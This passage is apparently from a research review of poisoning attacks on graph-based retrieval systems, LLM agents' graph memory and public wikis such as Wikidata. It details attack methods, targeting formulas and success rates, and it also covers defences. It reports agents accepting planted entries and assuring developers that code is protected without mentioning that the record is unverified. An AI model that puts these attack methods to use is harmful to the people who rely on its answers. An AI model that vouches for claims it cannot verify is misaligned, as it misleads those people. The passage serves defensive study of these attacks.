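The attack may not have caused most of the damage suggested by the very low similarity of 0.079. LightRAG lost 332 links from the war article, more than five for every word changed. But a language model can extract different relations from the same text each time it runs, or give the same entity a different name. Wen and colleagues report no comparison with a second graph built from the unchanged text, so the table does not show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. Retraining caused a similar problem in the experiments on embedding models.

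The entity count is also hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Splitting entities should produce more of them, yet all four graphs ended up with 6 to 20 percent fewer. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the edits did harm, since the synonym test also involved rebuilding the graph and lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. But the fall doesn't show that split entities were the cause.

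The scoring formula raises another doubt:

score = 0.25 × (change in entities) + 0.25 × (change in relations) + 0.5 × (1 − similarity to the original text)

Wen and colleagues say the last term keeps the new text close in meaning to the original, but as written it gives higher scores to versions that resemble the original less. If the experiments used this formula, some answers may have been lost because the content changed, not because the references broke.

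The same study includes a targeted attack, TKPA, which aims for a chosen answer to one question. It does insert false content, but it uses the graph to choose where. The attacker picks an entity from the question and scores each community that contains it:

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the entity's degree within the community, C is its betweenness there, and L is the length of the community's summary. Raising the degree from 2 to 5 doubles the score, while lengthening the summary from 100 to 200 words lowers it by only 13 percent. The formula therefore favours communities where the entity is central, even if their summaries are fairly long. The attacker then ranks the passages about the entity and its direct neighbours, and uses a language model to rewrite the top few, altering facts or tone.

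TKPA succeeded on 93.1 percent of questions about *The Little Prince* and on an average of 91.3 percent across three documents, compared with 70.4 percent for PoisonedRAG. Rewriting one passage was enough for 55.8 percent of questions, two for 81.3 percent and three for 91.2 percent, and rewriting more made little difference. The average edit length for each of the three documents was between 155 and 334 words. The 48-word edit that Wen and colleagues emphasise was the smallest they recorded.

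It is unclear how an outsider would carry out this attack. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the finished graph, but their method requires knowing the graph's communities, the community summaries and the entity's position in each community. An attacker could build a substitute graph from the same public text. However, if graphs built from the same text vary as much as the overlap figures might suggest, the substitute could lead the attacker to the wrong passages, and the study does not test this.

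An attack can also change text and links together. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning* presents BadGraph, which uses a language model to choose both kinds of change in graphs whose nodes contain text. The attack targets models that learn from such graphs, including graph neural networks, so its results are only weak evidence of how it would affect a retriever.

### Changes to the stored graph

Someone with write access can cut links directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GraphRAG-LTM* on a system that retrieves the ten chunks most similar to the question, collects the triples extracted from them and follows links to further chunks. The language model then answers from ten selected chunks. The attacker deletes 5 percent of the triples collected for the question, for example three out of 60.

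The attack first deletes bridges, which Tang and colleagues define as triples that join the central entities of different documents. This definition is looser than the one in the first section, because the path to the answer might not include such a triple.

Their strongest attack also rewords the question. It replaces up to five words, while keeping a minimum similarity to the original wording, to push the originally retrieved chunks down the ranking. The table shows answer F1, which measures word overlap between the response and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Contriever and BGE are retrievers, and the model in every row is LLaMA3-8B. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

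| Setting | No attack | Links cut | Question reworded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 52.3 | – | 26.2 | 23.7 |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 55.8 | 52.8 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
| Average of nine settings | 30.8 | – | 14.7 | 13.9 |

In the first row, F1 fell by 28.6 points, from 52.3 to 23.7, and the cuts accounted for only 2.5 of those points. The cuts added 0.8 points to the fall on average across all nine settings, and 0.9 with a second language model, Qwen3-8B. The first-row fall therefore came mostly from rewording the questions, which doesn't change the graph.

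The cuts probably did so little because deleting a triple does not delete the sentence it came from. If the initial search finds the right chunk, the language model can still read the fact there. The links matter more when that search goes wrong. Tang and colleagues measured how well the BGE system retrieved the chunks that support each answer, again as an F1 score:

| Change to the question | Links intact | Links cut |
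|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| Reworded using the retriever's rankings only | 37.9 | 31.3 |
| Reworded using the retriever's gradients | 33.5 | 31.8 |

After the milder rewording, the cuts lowered performance by 6.6 points instead of 1.3. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph normally helps the system recover from a poor first search, and that cutting the links between documents prevents this recovery. The stronger rewording left less for the cuts to damage. With the links intact, the milder rewording barely affected retrieval but still lowered answer quality, so part of the harm may come from the language model misreading the garbled question.

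For the same number of deletions, removing bridges damaged both answers and retrieval more than removing random triples. In the main experiments, random deletion left the average F1 for LLaMA3-8B at 30.8, the same as with no attack. But the attacker in this study edits the triples gathered for each question, which requires access to the system while it is answering. The experiments do not measure the effect of a permanent cut in the shared graph, which might affect many questions or none.

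An attacker with write access can also leave the extracted facts alone and alter what the system computed from them. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, tested three such changes on an index that the system had already built:

- writing false associations into an entity's stored summary
- adding links from an important entity to unrelated ones
- lowering the stored scores of top-ranked entities and raising those of middling ones

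The attacker needs a representative set of questions but no access to the original documents. The table gives the most successful type of change in each setting and, for comparison, the success rate of GRAGPoison. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another public set of multi-hop questions.

| System and questions | Most successful change | Items changed | Success rate | GRAGPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | Added links | 300 of 6,328 | 91.7% | 85.6% |
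| Microsoft GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Added links | 450 of 9,328 | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | Added links | 330 of 440,020 | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Altered scores | 49 of 311,419 | 94.4% | 87.2% |

Added links worked best in three of the four settings and false summaries in none. Most of the headline results therefore depend on false links, which are closer to ordinary graph poisoning than the emphasis on summaries and scores suggests. The altered scores are more unusual because they contain no text or relation for a fact-checker to examine, and 49 changes were enough.

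Park and colleagues also report that each change affected between 3.4 and 6.0 questions, but in three of the four settings this implies more affected questions than the 1,000 in the sample. In the first setting, 300 changes at 4.57 questions each would affect 1,371 questions, and two other settings exceed the limit by even more. In the fourth, 49 changes at 6.0 questions each would affect 294, which is possible but means that the 94.4 percent success rate cannot refer to all 1,000 questions. Park and colleagues count a success when a question that the system answered correctly before the attack gets a wrong answer afterwards, so the rate presumably covers only those questions.

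Rebuilding the whole index from the original documents should remove all three kinds of change, because the documents are intact. Comparing the extracted facts with the documents could miss altered summaries and scores.

### Hubs or bridges

An attacker targeting a single answer can remove fewer links by cutting a bridge than by deleting a hub. In the malware graph, deleting the hub DLL Injection removes five links, whereas deleting its link to Behavior Prevention on Endpoint removes one. Either way, the answer loses the same three remedies. Hubs make it easier to affect many different questions because they reach more of the graph.

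*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company protect its graph from theft by adding false content to it. The method, AURA, attaches an encrypted label to every entity and link, and the company's system uses a secret key to filter out the false ones. A thief without the key gets misleading answers. The owner is in the same position as an attacker with complete access who wants to spoil the answer to every question, so the scheme gives an idea of how few entities such an attacker would have to reach.

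AURA looks for the smallest set of entities that touches every link, a problem known as minimum vertex cover. Two entities are enough in the malware graph, since DLL Injection touches five links and Stuxnet touches the other two. On graphs of more than about 150,000 entities, finding the exact answer takes too long, so AURA uses an approximation. It repeatedly selects the entity u with the highest score, removes that entity and its links, and recalculates the scores:

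score(u) = sum over each neighbour v of degree(u) / degree(v)

An entity scores highly if it has many links and its neighbours have few. DLL Injection starts with a score of 5/3 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5, or about 21.7, and Stuxnet with 3/5 + 3 + 3, or 6.6. No other entity in the graph scores above 0.4.

In WebQSP, a benchmark with about 1.76 million entities, this method covered every link with 19,924 of them, or 1.1 percent. Selecting entities by degree until every link was covered took 20,144, only about 1 percent more. In this graph, at least, selecting by degree was almost as efficient, although Wang and colleagues argue against using degree alone because a list of the top hubs can leave whole regions of a graph untouched.

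For each selected entity, AURA generates false links and fake entities, then keeps the candidate that changes the system's answers most in a trial. On four benchmarks, these edits caused the system to give wrong answers to between 94 and 96 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before.

Targeting few entities still took many edits. A fake entity copies all the links of the real one, so imitating a hub takes many triples. The version of MetaQA, a graph about films, that Wang and colleagues tested for detection contained 252,145 false triples, while the standard MetaQA graph has only about 135,000 true ones. Their basic system also passes everything linked to an entity to the language model, so a false fact doesn't have to outrank a true one. Microsoft GraphRAG does rank its material, and AURA still spoiled about 92 percent of its previously correct answers, but with so many false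 triples, some were likely to rank highly. The study compares methods of choosing entities by the size of the set, not by the harm done, so it doesn't estimate the damage from, say, false facts attached to the 100 largest hubs.

The table sets these results side by side. The effects are not directly comparable because each study measures harm differently.

| Attack or method | Access | Targets | Edit budget | Effect |
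|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPA, Wen and colleagues | Source text | References to entities, chosen without seeing the graph | 32 to 60 words per document | Accuracy down from 95% to 50% |
| TKPA, Wen and colleagues | Source text and knowledge of the graph's structure | Passages near a well-connected entity in the question | 155 to 334 words on average | Chosen answer for 91% of questions |
| Link cuts, Tang and colleagues | Triples collected for each question | Links between documents | 5% of those triples | Answer F1 down from 55.8 to 52.8 |
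| Hop-Decayed Influence, Park and colleagues | Finished index and sample questions | Entities close to many questions | 49 to 450 items | 88% to 94% success |
| AURA, Wang and colleagues | Whole graph | Entities that together touch every link | 252,145 triples in MetaQA | 94% to 96% of correct answers lost |

None of these studies compares hubs with bridges on the same graph with the same number of edits. TKPA comes closest to a direct test. It ranks passages by the importance of their entity in the local graph, their similarity to the question and their emotional tone. The success rate was 65.3 percent when ranking by graph importance alone, 58.2 percent by similarity alone, and 91.2 percent by a weighted combination of all three. A well-connected entity is therefore a much better target if the text about it is also relevant to the question.

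Park and colleagues build this idea into their choice of targets. They start from the entities named in a set of questions and give every nearby entity a share of influence that halves with each step:

influence(v) = sum over all named entities s of 0.5^d(s, v)

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path between s and v, and the influence stops after four links. Suppose three questions ask how to mitigate Stuxnet, Duqu and BlackEnergy respectively. DLL Injection, the hub, is one link from each and gets 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. Stuxnet gets 1 for its own question and 0.25 for each of the other two, also 1.5, so the hub has no advantage. If 60 questions each named a different piece of malware that uses DLL Injection, the hub would get 30 and each piece of malware 15.75.

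This method finds entities that are hubs for the questions people ask, which can differ from the largest hubs in the graph. It can still choose poor targets. For example, a set of questions about people would give a high score to Wikidata's item for "human", even though few answers depend on it. Counting only the paths that lead to answers would avoid this, but the attacker would then need to know or guess the answers and how the system reaches them.

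The evidence against the importance of bridges is weaker, mainly because Tang and colleagues tested systems that also read the source text. An agent that queries a graph database may not have that text, so a missing link could have been its only route to the answer.

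## Direct edits to graphs that language models and agents query

An attacker with write access can change a graph's triples directly, without relying on a system to extract a false fact from text. The damage depends on how much the system uses what it retrieves. In 2020, researchers found that some question-answering models used their graphs so little that even wholesale changes to the graphs hardly affected the models. By contrast, agents tested in 2026 accepted a plausible false entry almost every time researchers asked them about it directly.

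### Models that made little use of their graphs

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked whether models use a knowledge graph as a person would. They trained each model with an intact graph, froze the model's weights, changed every triple and tested the model again. A model that reasoned from the facts should have done much worse with the changed graph.

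The question-answering models chose between answers to questions about everyday knowledge, with help from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts such as (Child, AtLocation, Classroom). Each model turned the question and a candidate answer into one vector and the related part of the graph into another, then scored the candidate from both. Raman and colleagues also tested systems that recommend items to users. They changed the graphs in five ways:

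- swapping the relations of two random triples
- replacing a relation with the one that fits the two entities worst
- replacing a triple's object with an entity that has no link to the subject
- deleting all but ten triples
- training a program to choose replacement relations that make the facts less plausible but keep the model's performance high

They found that extensive changes to the graph could leave the model's performance almost intact. The program was trained to find such changes, so its success alone would show only that they exist. But simple rules that ignored the model's performance could also produce them.

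This is probably because the models took most of what they needed from the text of the question. A model that ignores its graph is hard to mislead by editing the graph, but its operator also gains little from having one. The result also casts doubt on the common practice of explaining an answer by showing the graph paths that the model weighted most heavily. If the model can give the same answer with a nonsensical path, the path is poor evidence of how it reached that answer.

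These models were small by current standards, and the changes were not designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Most of the systems below put the retrieved facts into a language model's prompt as text, where they influence the answer more directly.

### False triples in a retrieval graph

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, tested an attacker who can read a graph and add triples to it but cannot delete any. The attacker knows the question but not the correct answer, and uses only entities and relations that the graph already contains, so no unfamiliar name appears. The attack has three steps:

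1. A language model suggests plausible wrong answers, and the attacker keeps five that exist as entities in the graph.
2. Another model, trained on graph data, predicts which relations lead from the entity in the question to its answer.
3. The attacker follows these relations through the graph up to the last one, then uses that relation to attach the wrong answers. If the path does not exist, the attacker builds it through a randomly chosen entity.

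For a question about how to mitigate Stuxnet, the predicted relations would be "uses" and "mitigated by". Following "uses" leads to DLL Injection, where the attacker could attach User Training if the graph already had an entity with that name. This would add the false triple from the first section.

Zhao and colleagues limited the edits to 20 added triples per question, four for each wrong answer. The two question sets, WebQSP (1,628 questions) and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ, 3,531 questions), are based on Freebase. About a third of the WebQSP questions and nearly 60 percent of the CWQ questions need two or more hops. The edits were made to a stored extract for each question rather than to the whole of Freebase. These extracts averaged about 4,200 triples, so the additions came to about 0.5 percent of what the system could search.

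The attacks targeted four systems. RoG predicts sequences of relations, follows them through the graph and answers with a model trained on graph data. GCR generates only paths that exist in the graph and uses a general-purpose model to choose the final answer. SubgraphRAG scores triples one by one and lists the best in the prompt. G-retriever selects a connected part of the graph and passes it to the language model as a vector. The table shows results on WebQSP, in percent. F1 measures how well a system's list of answers matches the correct list.

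| System | F1, no attack | F1, random triples | F1, chosen triples | Correct answer ranked first, before and after | Attacker's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 79.6, 48.5 | 42.8 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 76.7, 66.2 | 18.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 64.5, 59.6 | 15.0 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 78.5, 69.1 | 14.4 |

After the attack, RoG gave exactly the right list of answers for 8.9 percent of questions, down from 45.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the attack corrupted about 81 percent of the originally correct answers. But a list with even one false item counts as wrong on this measure, and RoG still included at least one correct answer for 75.6 percent of questions, down from 85.9 percent. In one example, RoG had to name a language spoken in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office.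 It answered Spanish before the attack, and Italian, German, French and Spanish afterwards. The true path was still in the graph because the attacker could not remove it.

RoG was also at a disadvantage because the attacker predicted the relations with RoG's own published model, which RoG uses to decide where to search. The false triples were therefore likely to be where RoG searched. The other three systems lost between 10 and 25 percent of their F1, which better indicates the effect of an attacker who does not know which system will query the graph.

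The difference in robustness between GCR and RoG probably comes mostly from the paths each system considers, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR resisted well because a general-purpose model chooses its final answer. When they gave RoG's retrieved paths to GPT-3.5, the model used in GCR, F1 still fell by 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for GCR. With five other models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, F1 on RoG's paths fell by between 39 and 46 percent.

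Getting the systems to retrieve false triples was much easier than getting them to give false answers. Both RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved at least one false triple for over 90 percent of the attacked questions. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved a false triple. When it did, false answers usually made up a large part of its answer list. The one-half figure comes from one question set and one system, which used GPT-3.5, now an old model.

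### A production graph of 42 million nodes

In these experiments, the model could usually compare the false triples with true ones, but an agent that queries a database may receive only the attacker's entry. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested this case on a company's graph of its own software. The graph records which functions call one another, which packages a project depends on and where programs send monitoring data. Agents query it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools.

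The table describes six scenarios by their outcome. SQL injection is an attack that gets a database to run hostile input as a command.

| Scenario | Nodes added | What the agent concluded | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake package | 3 | This is the latest version to use | The package belonged to the attacker |
| Hidden dependency | 3 | The project legitimately depends on this library | The library was malicious |
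| Fake safety check | 3 | The risk of SQL injection appears to be mitigated | The function that makes the input safe did not exist |
| Redirected monitoring | 4 | Security events are being collected | The events went to the attacker |
| Unsafe code examples | 6 | This is an established pattern to follow | The code was vulnerable |
| Changed properties | 0 | An existing function has been made safe | Nobody had fixed it |

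Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran the five node-adding scenarios on the production graph, then removed all 19 added nodes. Before they added the fake safety check, the agent found no record of the relevant function and said it could not confirm any protection. After the edit, it followed the false chain of function calls to the wrong conclusion.

The test consisted of 30 trials on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model had a tool for querying the graph and had to say whether the function was protected against SQL injection. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. The raters had initially classed six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as mixed because they contained caveats. Not counting these as acceptances gives 263 of 269, or about 98 percent. The models also accepted the fake package in all 270 trials.

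In these trials, the tool returned the same false entries whatever query the model wrote, rather than searching the production graph. The trials therefore measured only whether the model adopted false entries once it had retrieved them. Repeating the trials with a live database gave nearly identical results. In a graph of 42 million nodes, the agent would also have to write a query that matches the false entries. The runs on the production graph show that this can happen but not how often.

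When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9 percent for GPT-5-mini and 55.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues explain that the models hedged instead of committing to a verdict, so the lower rates do not mean that the models usually detected the false entry. A developer who read a hedged answer could still believe in a safety check that does not exist.

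The quality of the false entries also affected whether models accepted them. Three models rejected every entry with a suspicious name, and accepted entries with reasonable names but inconsistent details in 15 to 32 percent of trials. They accepted every entry that followed the graph's naming conventions and mentioned a security standard. The same models mostly rejected the unsafe code examples, accepting them in 0 to 20 percent of ten trials each, because they identified the code as insecure. The models judged whether an entry looked right but could not see its source.

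### Pasted data and data from a tool

Whether GPT-5.1 accepted the false claim depended on how the data reached it. It accepted the claim in none of 30 trials when the researchers pasted the data into the conversation as text, and in all 30 when the same claim arrived through a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it nearly every time either way. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that tests with pasted data can make a model look safer than it is when it works as an agent.

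The advice to test agents with real tools is sound, but other results make the explanation less clear. In a separate set of 20 trials per condition, GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted data every time when the names of the false nodes began with a label marking them as a security test, and never without the label. One would expect such a label to make a model more suspicious. A model this sensitive to a label may be reacting to some other small difference between the pasted and tool versions.

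A more detailed experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied four features of the message, with ten trials for each of the 16 combinations. Claude accepted the claim every time the data came in JSON, a structured format that tools often use, and every time it came in a user's message. When a tool returned plain text, acceptance fell to between 40 and 90 percent in three of the four combinations.

These findings don't show how current models behave. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, returned errors instead of results in every trial with pasted data. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues advise organisations to repeat the tests after every model upgrade, since a newer version may be more or less susceptible.

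### Which defences worked

*Oracle Poisoning* gives the number of defences as five in its abstract and six in its introduction. It reports a result or a definite verdict for six, listed below, and proposes several others without testing them.

| Defence | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access for agents' tools | None needed | Nobody can edit the graph through these tools |
| A second source, here a search of the source code | 10 on each of three models | Acceptance fell from 100% to 0%, 0% and 25% |
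| Warnings in the system prompt | Number not given | No measurable effect |
| An earlier copy of the graph for comparison | 30 on each of three models for changed properties | Helped against added nodes; 97% to 100% still accepted changed properties |
| A follow-up asking whether a named node might be fake | 30 on each of three models | The model changed its mind in 97% to 100% of trials with a tool |
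| A follow-up asking for a general review of the evidence | 30 on each of three models | The model doubted false data in 73% to 100% of trials, and true data equally often |

Read-only access stops an agent from editing the graph, whichever model the agent uses, because the database enforces the restriction. It does not stop edits made through an import process, an administrator's account or an upstream supplier.

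The second source, a code search, worked because it directly contradicted the graph by showing that the supposed safety function did not exist. The models usually pointed out the discrepancy. In an earlier test, the agent could check a list of work items that contained nothing about the function, but it reasoned that not every code change appears in such a list and kept its conclusion. A source that merely lacks supporting evidence may therefore give little protection. With no acceptances in only ten trials, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 31 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

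The follow-up about a named node is less useful than its success rate suggests, because someone must already suspect the right node. The paper also gives no figures for how often the models abandoned a true entry after the same challenge. The models expressed doubt about true and false data equally after the general follow-up, so the specific one may have worked partly because they changed their answers whenever they were challenged.

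### Is the agent at fault?

An agent that has only one database and no contrary evidence arguably does nothing wrong by believing what the database says. On this view, the fault lies with whoever left the database open to edits. The experiments offer some support for this, since the agent reached the right conclusion from the unedited graph, and the models rejected entries that looked suspicious and changed their conclusions when a second source disagreed. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test people. They acknowledge that a human analyst might accept the same entries, in which case the weakness would lie in the data and not in the AI.

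The objection is weaker when the agent has reason to be careful. In the trials with prompt warnings, the system prompt instructed models to verify tool results independently or treat outside data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning but still accepted the false entries. They had no other source to check, so they could not have verified the claim, but they could have said so. Believing the database may be reasonable, but it is harder to defend telling a developer that the code is safe without mentioning that the record is unverified.

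In the system Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, fixing write access would still do more to prevent the attack than making the model more cautious. Changes to the graph needed no review and no record of who made them, unlike changes to the company's source code. The researchers also assessed four other code-analysis products from public documentation, without attacking them. They judged that one, Sourcegraph with its Cody assistant, met all five conditions for the attack: a data store that agents query, write access, no record of where entries came from, agents that treat results as true, and no check against the original source.

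### Graphs that serve as an agent's memory

Operators cannot close write access if agents have to write to the graph as part of their work. Some agents store facts, preferences and earlier decisions in a graph for use in later sessions, and several agents may share one. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such a memory in which the attacker adds only links. These links change which genuine records the system selects, without adding any false statement for the agent to read.

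In one test, an agent had to pay whichever of two writers was born first, Karen Joy Fowler or Bruce Chatwin. Six added links moved the record with the answer from first to second in the ranking, and the agent paid Fowler instead of Chatwin. Everything the agent read was genuine, and the false links were not among the retrieved records, so a defence that checks the provenance of those records would have found nothing wrong. GRAGPoison also adds links to change a ranking, but it adds them through text that a defence can inspect.

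This test used HippoRAG 2, which selects records with Personalized PageRank. The method models a walker that starts at the entries matching the question and, at each step, either follows a random link or jumps back to a starting entry. The records where the walker spends the most time go to the language model.

A record that matches the question directly has a minimum score, whatever links an attacker adds:

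score ≥ α · s

α is the probability of jumping back, 0.5 in these tests, and s is the share of jumps that land on the record. With five equally likely starting entries, each has a minimum of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. A record that the walker can reach only through links has a minimum of zero, so it is easier to displace. The answer to a multi-hop question is often such a record.

Fei and colleagues calculate that an attacker can give a wrong record a score of at most 0.05, and conclude that nobody can displace a record with a minimum score of 0.10. But 0.05 is what one starting entry can pass along a link. If all five starting entries linked to the same wrong record, it could receive up to 0.25 and overtake a direct match. Elsewhere, they treat 0.05 as a lower limit that rises with more links. A single wrong record would move the direct match down only one place, not off a list of five, but the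 payment example shows that losing one place can be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Accumulability

Fei and colleagues call the property that makes a selection method vulnerable "accumulability". A method has it if added links can change a substantial part of the score that decides which records make the list, and change it enough to alter the list. They tested this on five methods. Graphiti is an open-source graph memory with several ways of selecting records, and Mem0 is another memory system.

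| Selection method | What links affect | Result of adding links |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized PageRank, HippoRAG 2 | Which records make the list | Wrong answers on all four question sets |
| Community summaries, Graphiti | Which group an entity belongs to | Hidden harm for 27 of 38 targets, chosen because they were easy |
| Distance from a central entity, Graphiti | Only the order of a list chosen by text | 0 of 28 records displaced |
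| Combined text rankings, Graphiti | Nothing | 0 of 8 results changed |
| Vector search, Mem0 | Nothing | List unchanged |

A method can depend heavily on links without being vulnerable. Fei and colleagues replaced each link-based method with a text-only one and measured how much the list of records changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The score was 0.63 for distance in Graphiti and 0.24 for PageRank, yet only PageRank let the attacker displace records. Graphiti uses text similarity to decide which records qualify before it uses links to order them.

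Most attacks on HippoRAG 2 failed. Of the questions the system had answered correctly before the attack, it got 4.8 percent wrong afterward in HotpotQA, 10.8 percent in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19.8 percent in MuSiQue. In LoCoMo, a set of long, multi-session conversations, the median was 14.5 percent. The attacker in these tests knew the correct answer, but one who did not still succeeded on 4.0 percent of HotpotQA questions. These rates are far below the 88 percent that Park and colleagues reported for added links in the same system on HotpotQA. The gap has no obvious explanation, so both figures warrant caution.

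Fei and colleagues emphasize the consequences more than the rate. In 499 trials where the agent's answer triggered a payment, 28 payments went to the wrong recipient. The researchers call these payments real and irreversible, but they were entries in a test ledger and involved no money. They also classify only 18 of the 28 as cases in which every record behind the decision was genuine. When one compromised agent edited a memory that another agent used, 17 of 132 payments went to the wrong recipient. In 35 attempts, an attacker who could add only text never caused harm without that text appearing among the retrieved records.

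Defences that check retrieved records did not help. A-MemGuard, which compares an agent's memories for consistency, stopped none of 60 hidden cases. Fei and colleagues propose AuthSelect, which removes every link from an unauthenticated writer, repeats the selection and compares the two results. If they differ, the system uses the result obtained without those links or asks for approval. AuthSelect stopped all the hidden cases and increased response time by 2 to 3 percent.

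That success was partly built into the experiment, because the software knew exactly which links the attacker had added and could restore the original graph by removing them. A real system would need a reliable record of where every link came from, and it would lose useful links from unverified writers. In a small test of nine cases, removing all unverified links eliminated the benefit of the useful ones. A policy that applied the stricter check only to actions requiring authenticated information kept the benefit and still blocked the attack.

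## Manipulation of Wikidata, Wikipedia and other public sources

A company can restrict who writes to its own graph, but Wikidata and Wikipedia let almost anyone edit. Volunteers remove most obvious vandalism, often within hours. Correcting a wiki does not correct existing copies, however, so an AI system may still use the vandalized version if it or its supplier copied the page before the correction.

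Unlike the document authors in earlier sections, a wiki editor can also delete or reword a true fact.

### From a public edit to an AI answer

An edit can reach an AI system by four routes. In the table, a revert is an edit that undoes an earlier one.

| Route | What the system reads | What a revert changes |
|---|---|---|
| Live retrieval | The current page, or a search engine's recent copy, at the time of the question | New answers, once the page or the search engine's copy updates |
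| Search panels and voice assistants | Facts that a company has copied into its own database | Nothing until the company refreshes its copy |
| Periodic snapshots | A dated copy of the whole source, used for training graphs, document indexes and datasets | Nothing in that snapshot, only in later ones |
| Training data | Text or triples that a model has already learned from | Nothing until someone retrains the model on corrected data |

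When a system retrieves pages live, a false edit does more harm the longer it stays up. Suppose 100 people an hour ask the system how to mitigate DLL injection, and a false answer stays on the page for two and a half hours. The system could give up to 250 wrong answers, but it would stop giving them once the edit was removed.

To get into a snapshot, an edit only has to be live when the source is copied. If an operator copies the source every 30 days at a time the attacker cannot predict, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has a 0.35 percent chance of being copied (2.5 hours out of 720). If it is copied, every system built on that snapshot inherits the false fact and may keep it for years.

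In 2017, somebody changed Bulgaria's Wikidata entry to list the pop song "Despacito" as its national anthem, and iPhone users who asked their voice assistant for the anthem got that answer (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, 2025). This is a rare case of a known edit to a public knowledge graph visibly changing what an AI product told its users.

Manipulated information is hardest to trace when it reaches an AI system through training data. A chatbot that searches the web can link to the page it used, so a user can check it. Anika Collier Navaroli warns in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) that citations and sources disappear once material becomes part of a model's training data.

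### False edits that survive in snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data, without examining how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could do this. English Wikipedia supplied over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and offers regular snapshots instead, so training datasets use those. An attacker who edits an article shortly before it is copied into a snapshot needs the edit to survive only until then.

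Carlini and colleagues studied the edit history of English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, without making any edits themselves, and measured how long editors took to revert changes. About 32 percent of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. From these times, and an estimate of how well an attacker could predict when an article would be copied, they calculated that a malicious edit would have reached the snapshot for at least 6.5 percent of articles.

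The 6.5 percent figure is an estimated success rate for one attempt per article, not the share of Wikipedia that contained false text. The researchers expected limits on editing speed and blocks on IP addresses to stop anyone from achieving that rate across the whole site. These defenses matter less to an attacker who wants to change one article and can try again for the next snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

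The analysis covers only edits that somebody reverted. A false value that nobody notices stays in every later snapshot, no matter when the attacker adds it, so the 6.5 percent figure describes crude vandalism better than careful manipulation. The figure is also specific to Wikipedia articles. The same mechanism applies to Wikidata, which also publishes downloadable copies, but the percentage may differ because Wikidata's editors may revert bad edits at a different speed.

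Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, which would make it harder to predict when a given article will be copied. Alternatively, it could hold back each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that on English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Neither change would remove an edit that looks correct to a reviewer. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before publication. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

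### How Wikidata checks edits

Wikidata relies mainly on checking edits after they are published. Volunteers called patrollers look through recent changes and revert the bad ones. Property constraints are rules about how to use a relation, for example that a person should have only one date of birth. Breaking a constraint usually produces a warning rather than blocking the edit. Editors can also attach a reference to a statement to show where it came from.

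All of these checks have gaps that a careful attacker can use. A rule that an anthem must be a musical work would accept "Despacito". A reference helps only if somebody checks that it supports the statement, and many statements have no reference. Patrollers also have far too many edits to read. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017) reported more than 6,000 human edits an hour, of which 0.1 to 0.2 percent, or about 6 to 12, were malicious. By 2025 Wikidata was receiving about ten edits a second.

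Wikimedia therefore uses software that gives each edit a risk score, so that patrollers can start with the most suspicious. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes a model that caught 89 percent of vandalism while cutting patrollers' work by 98 percent. At those rates, if 9 of 6,000 edits in an hour were malicious, patrollers would have to read 120 edits, including about 8 of the malicious ones. That workload would be manageable, although more than nine out of ten warnings would be false alarms.

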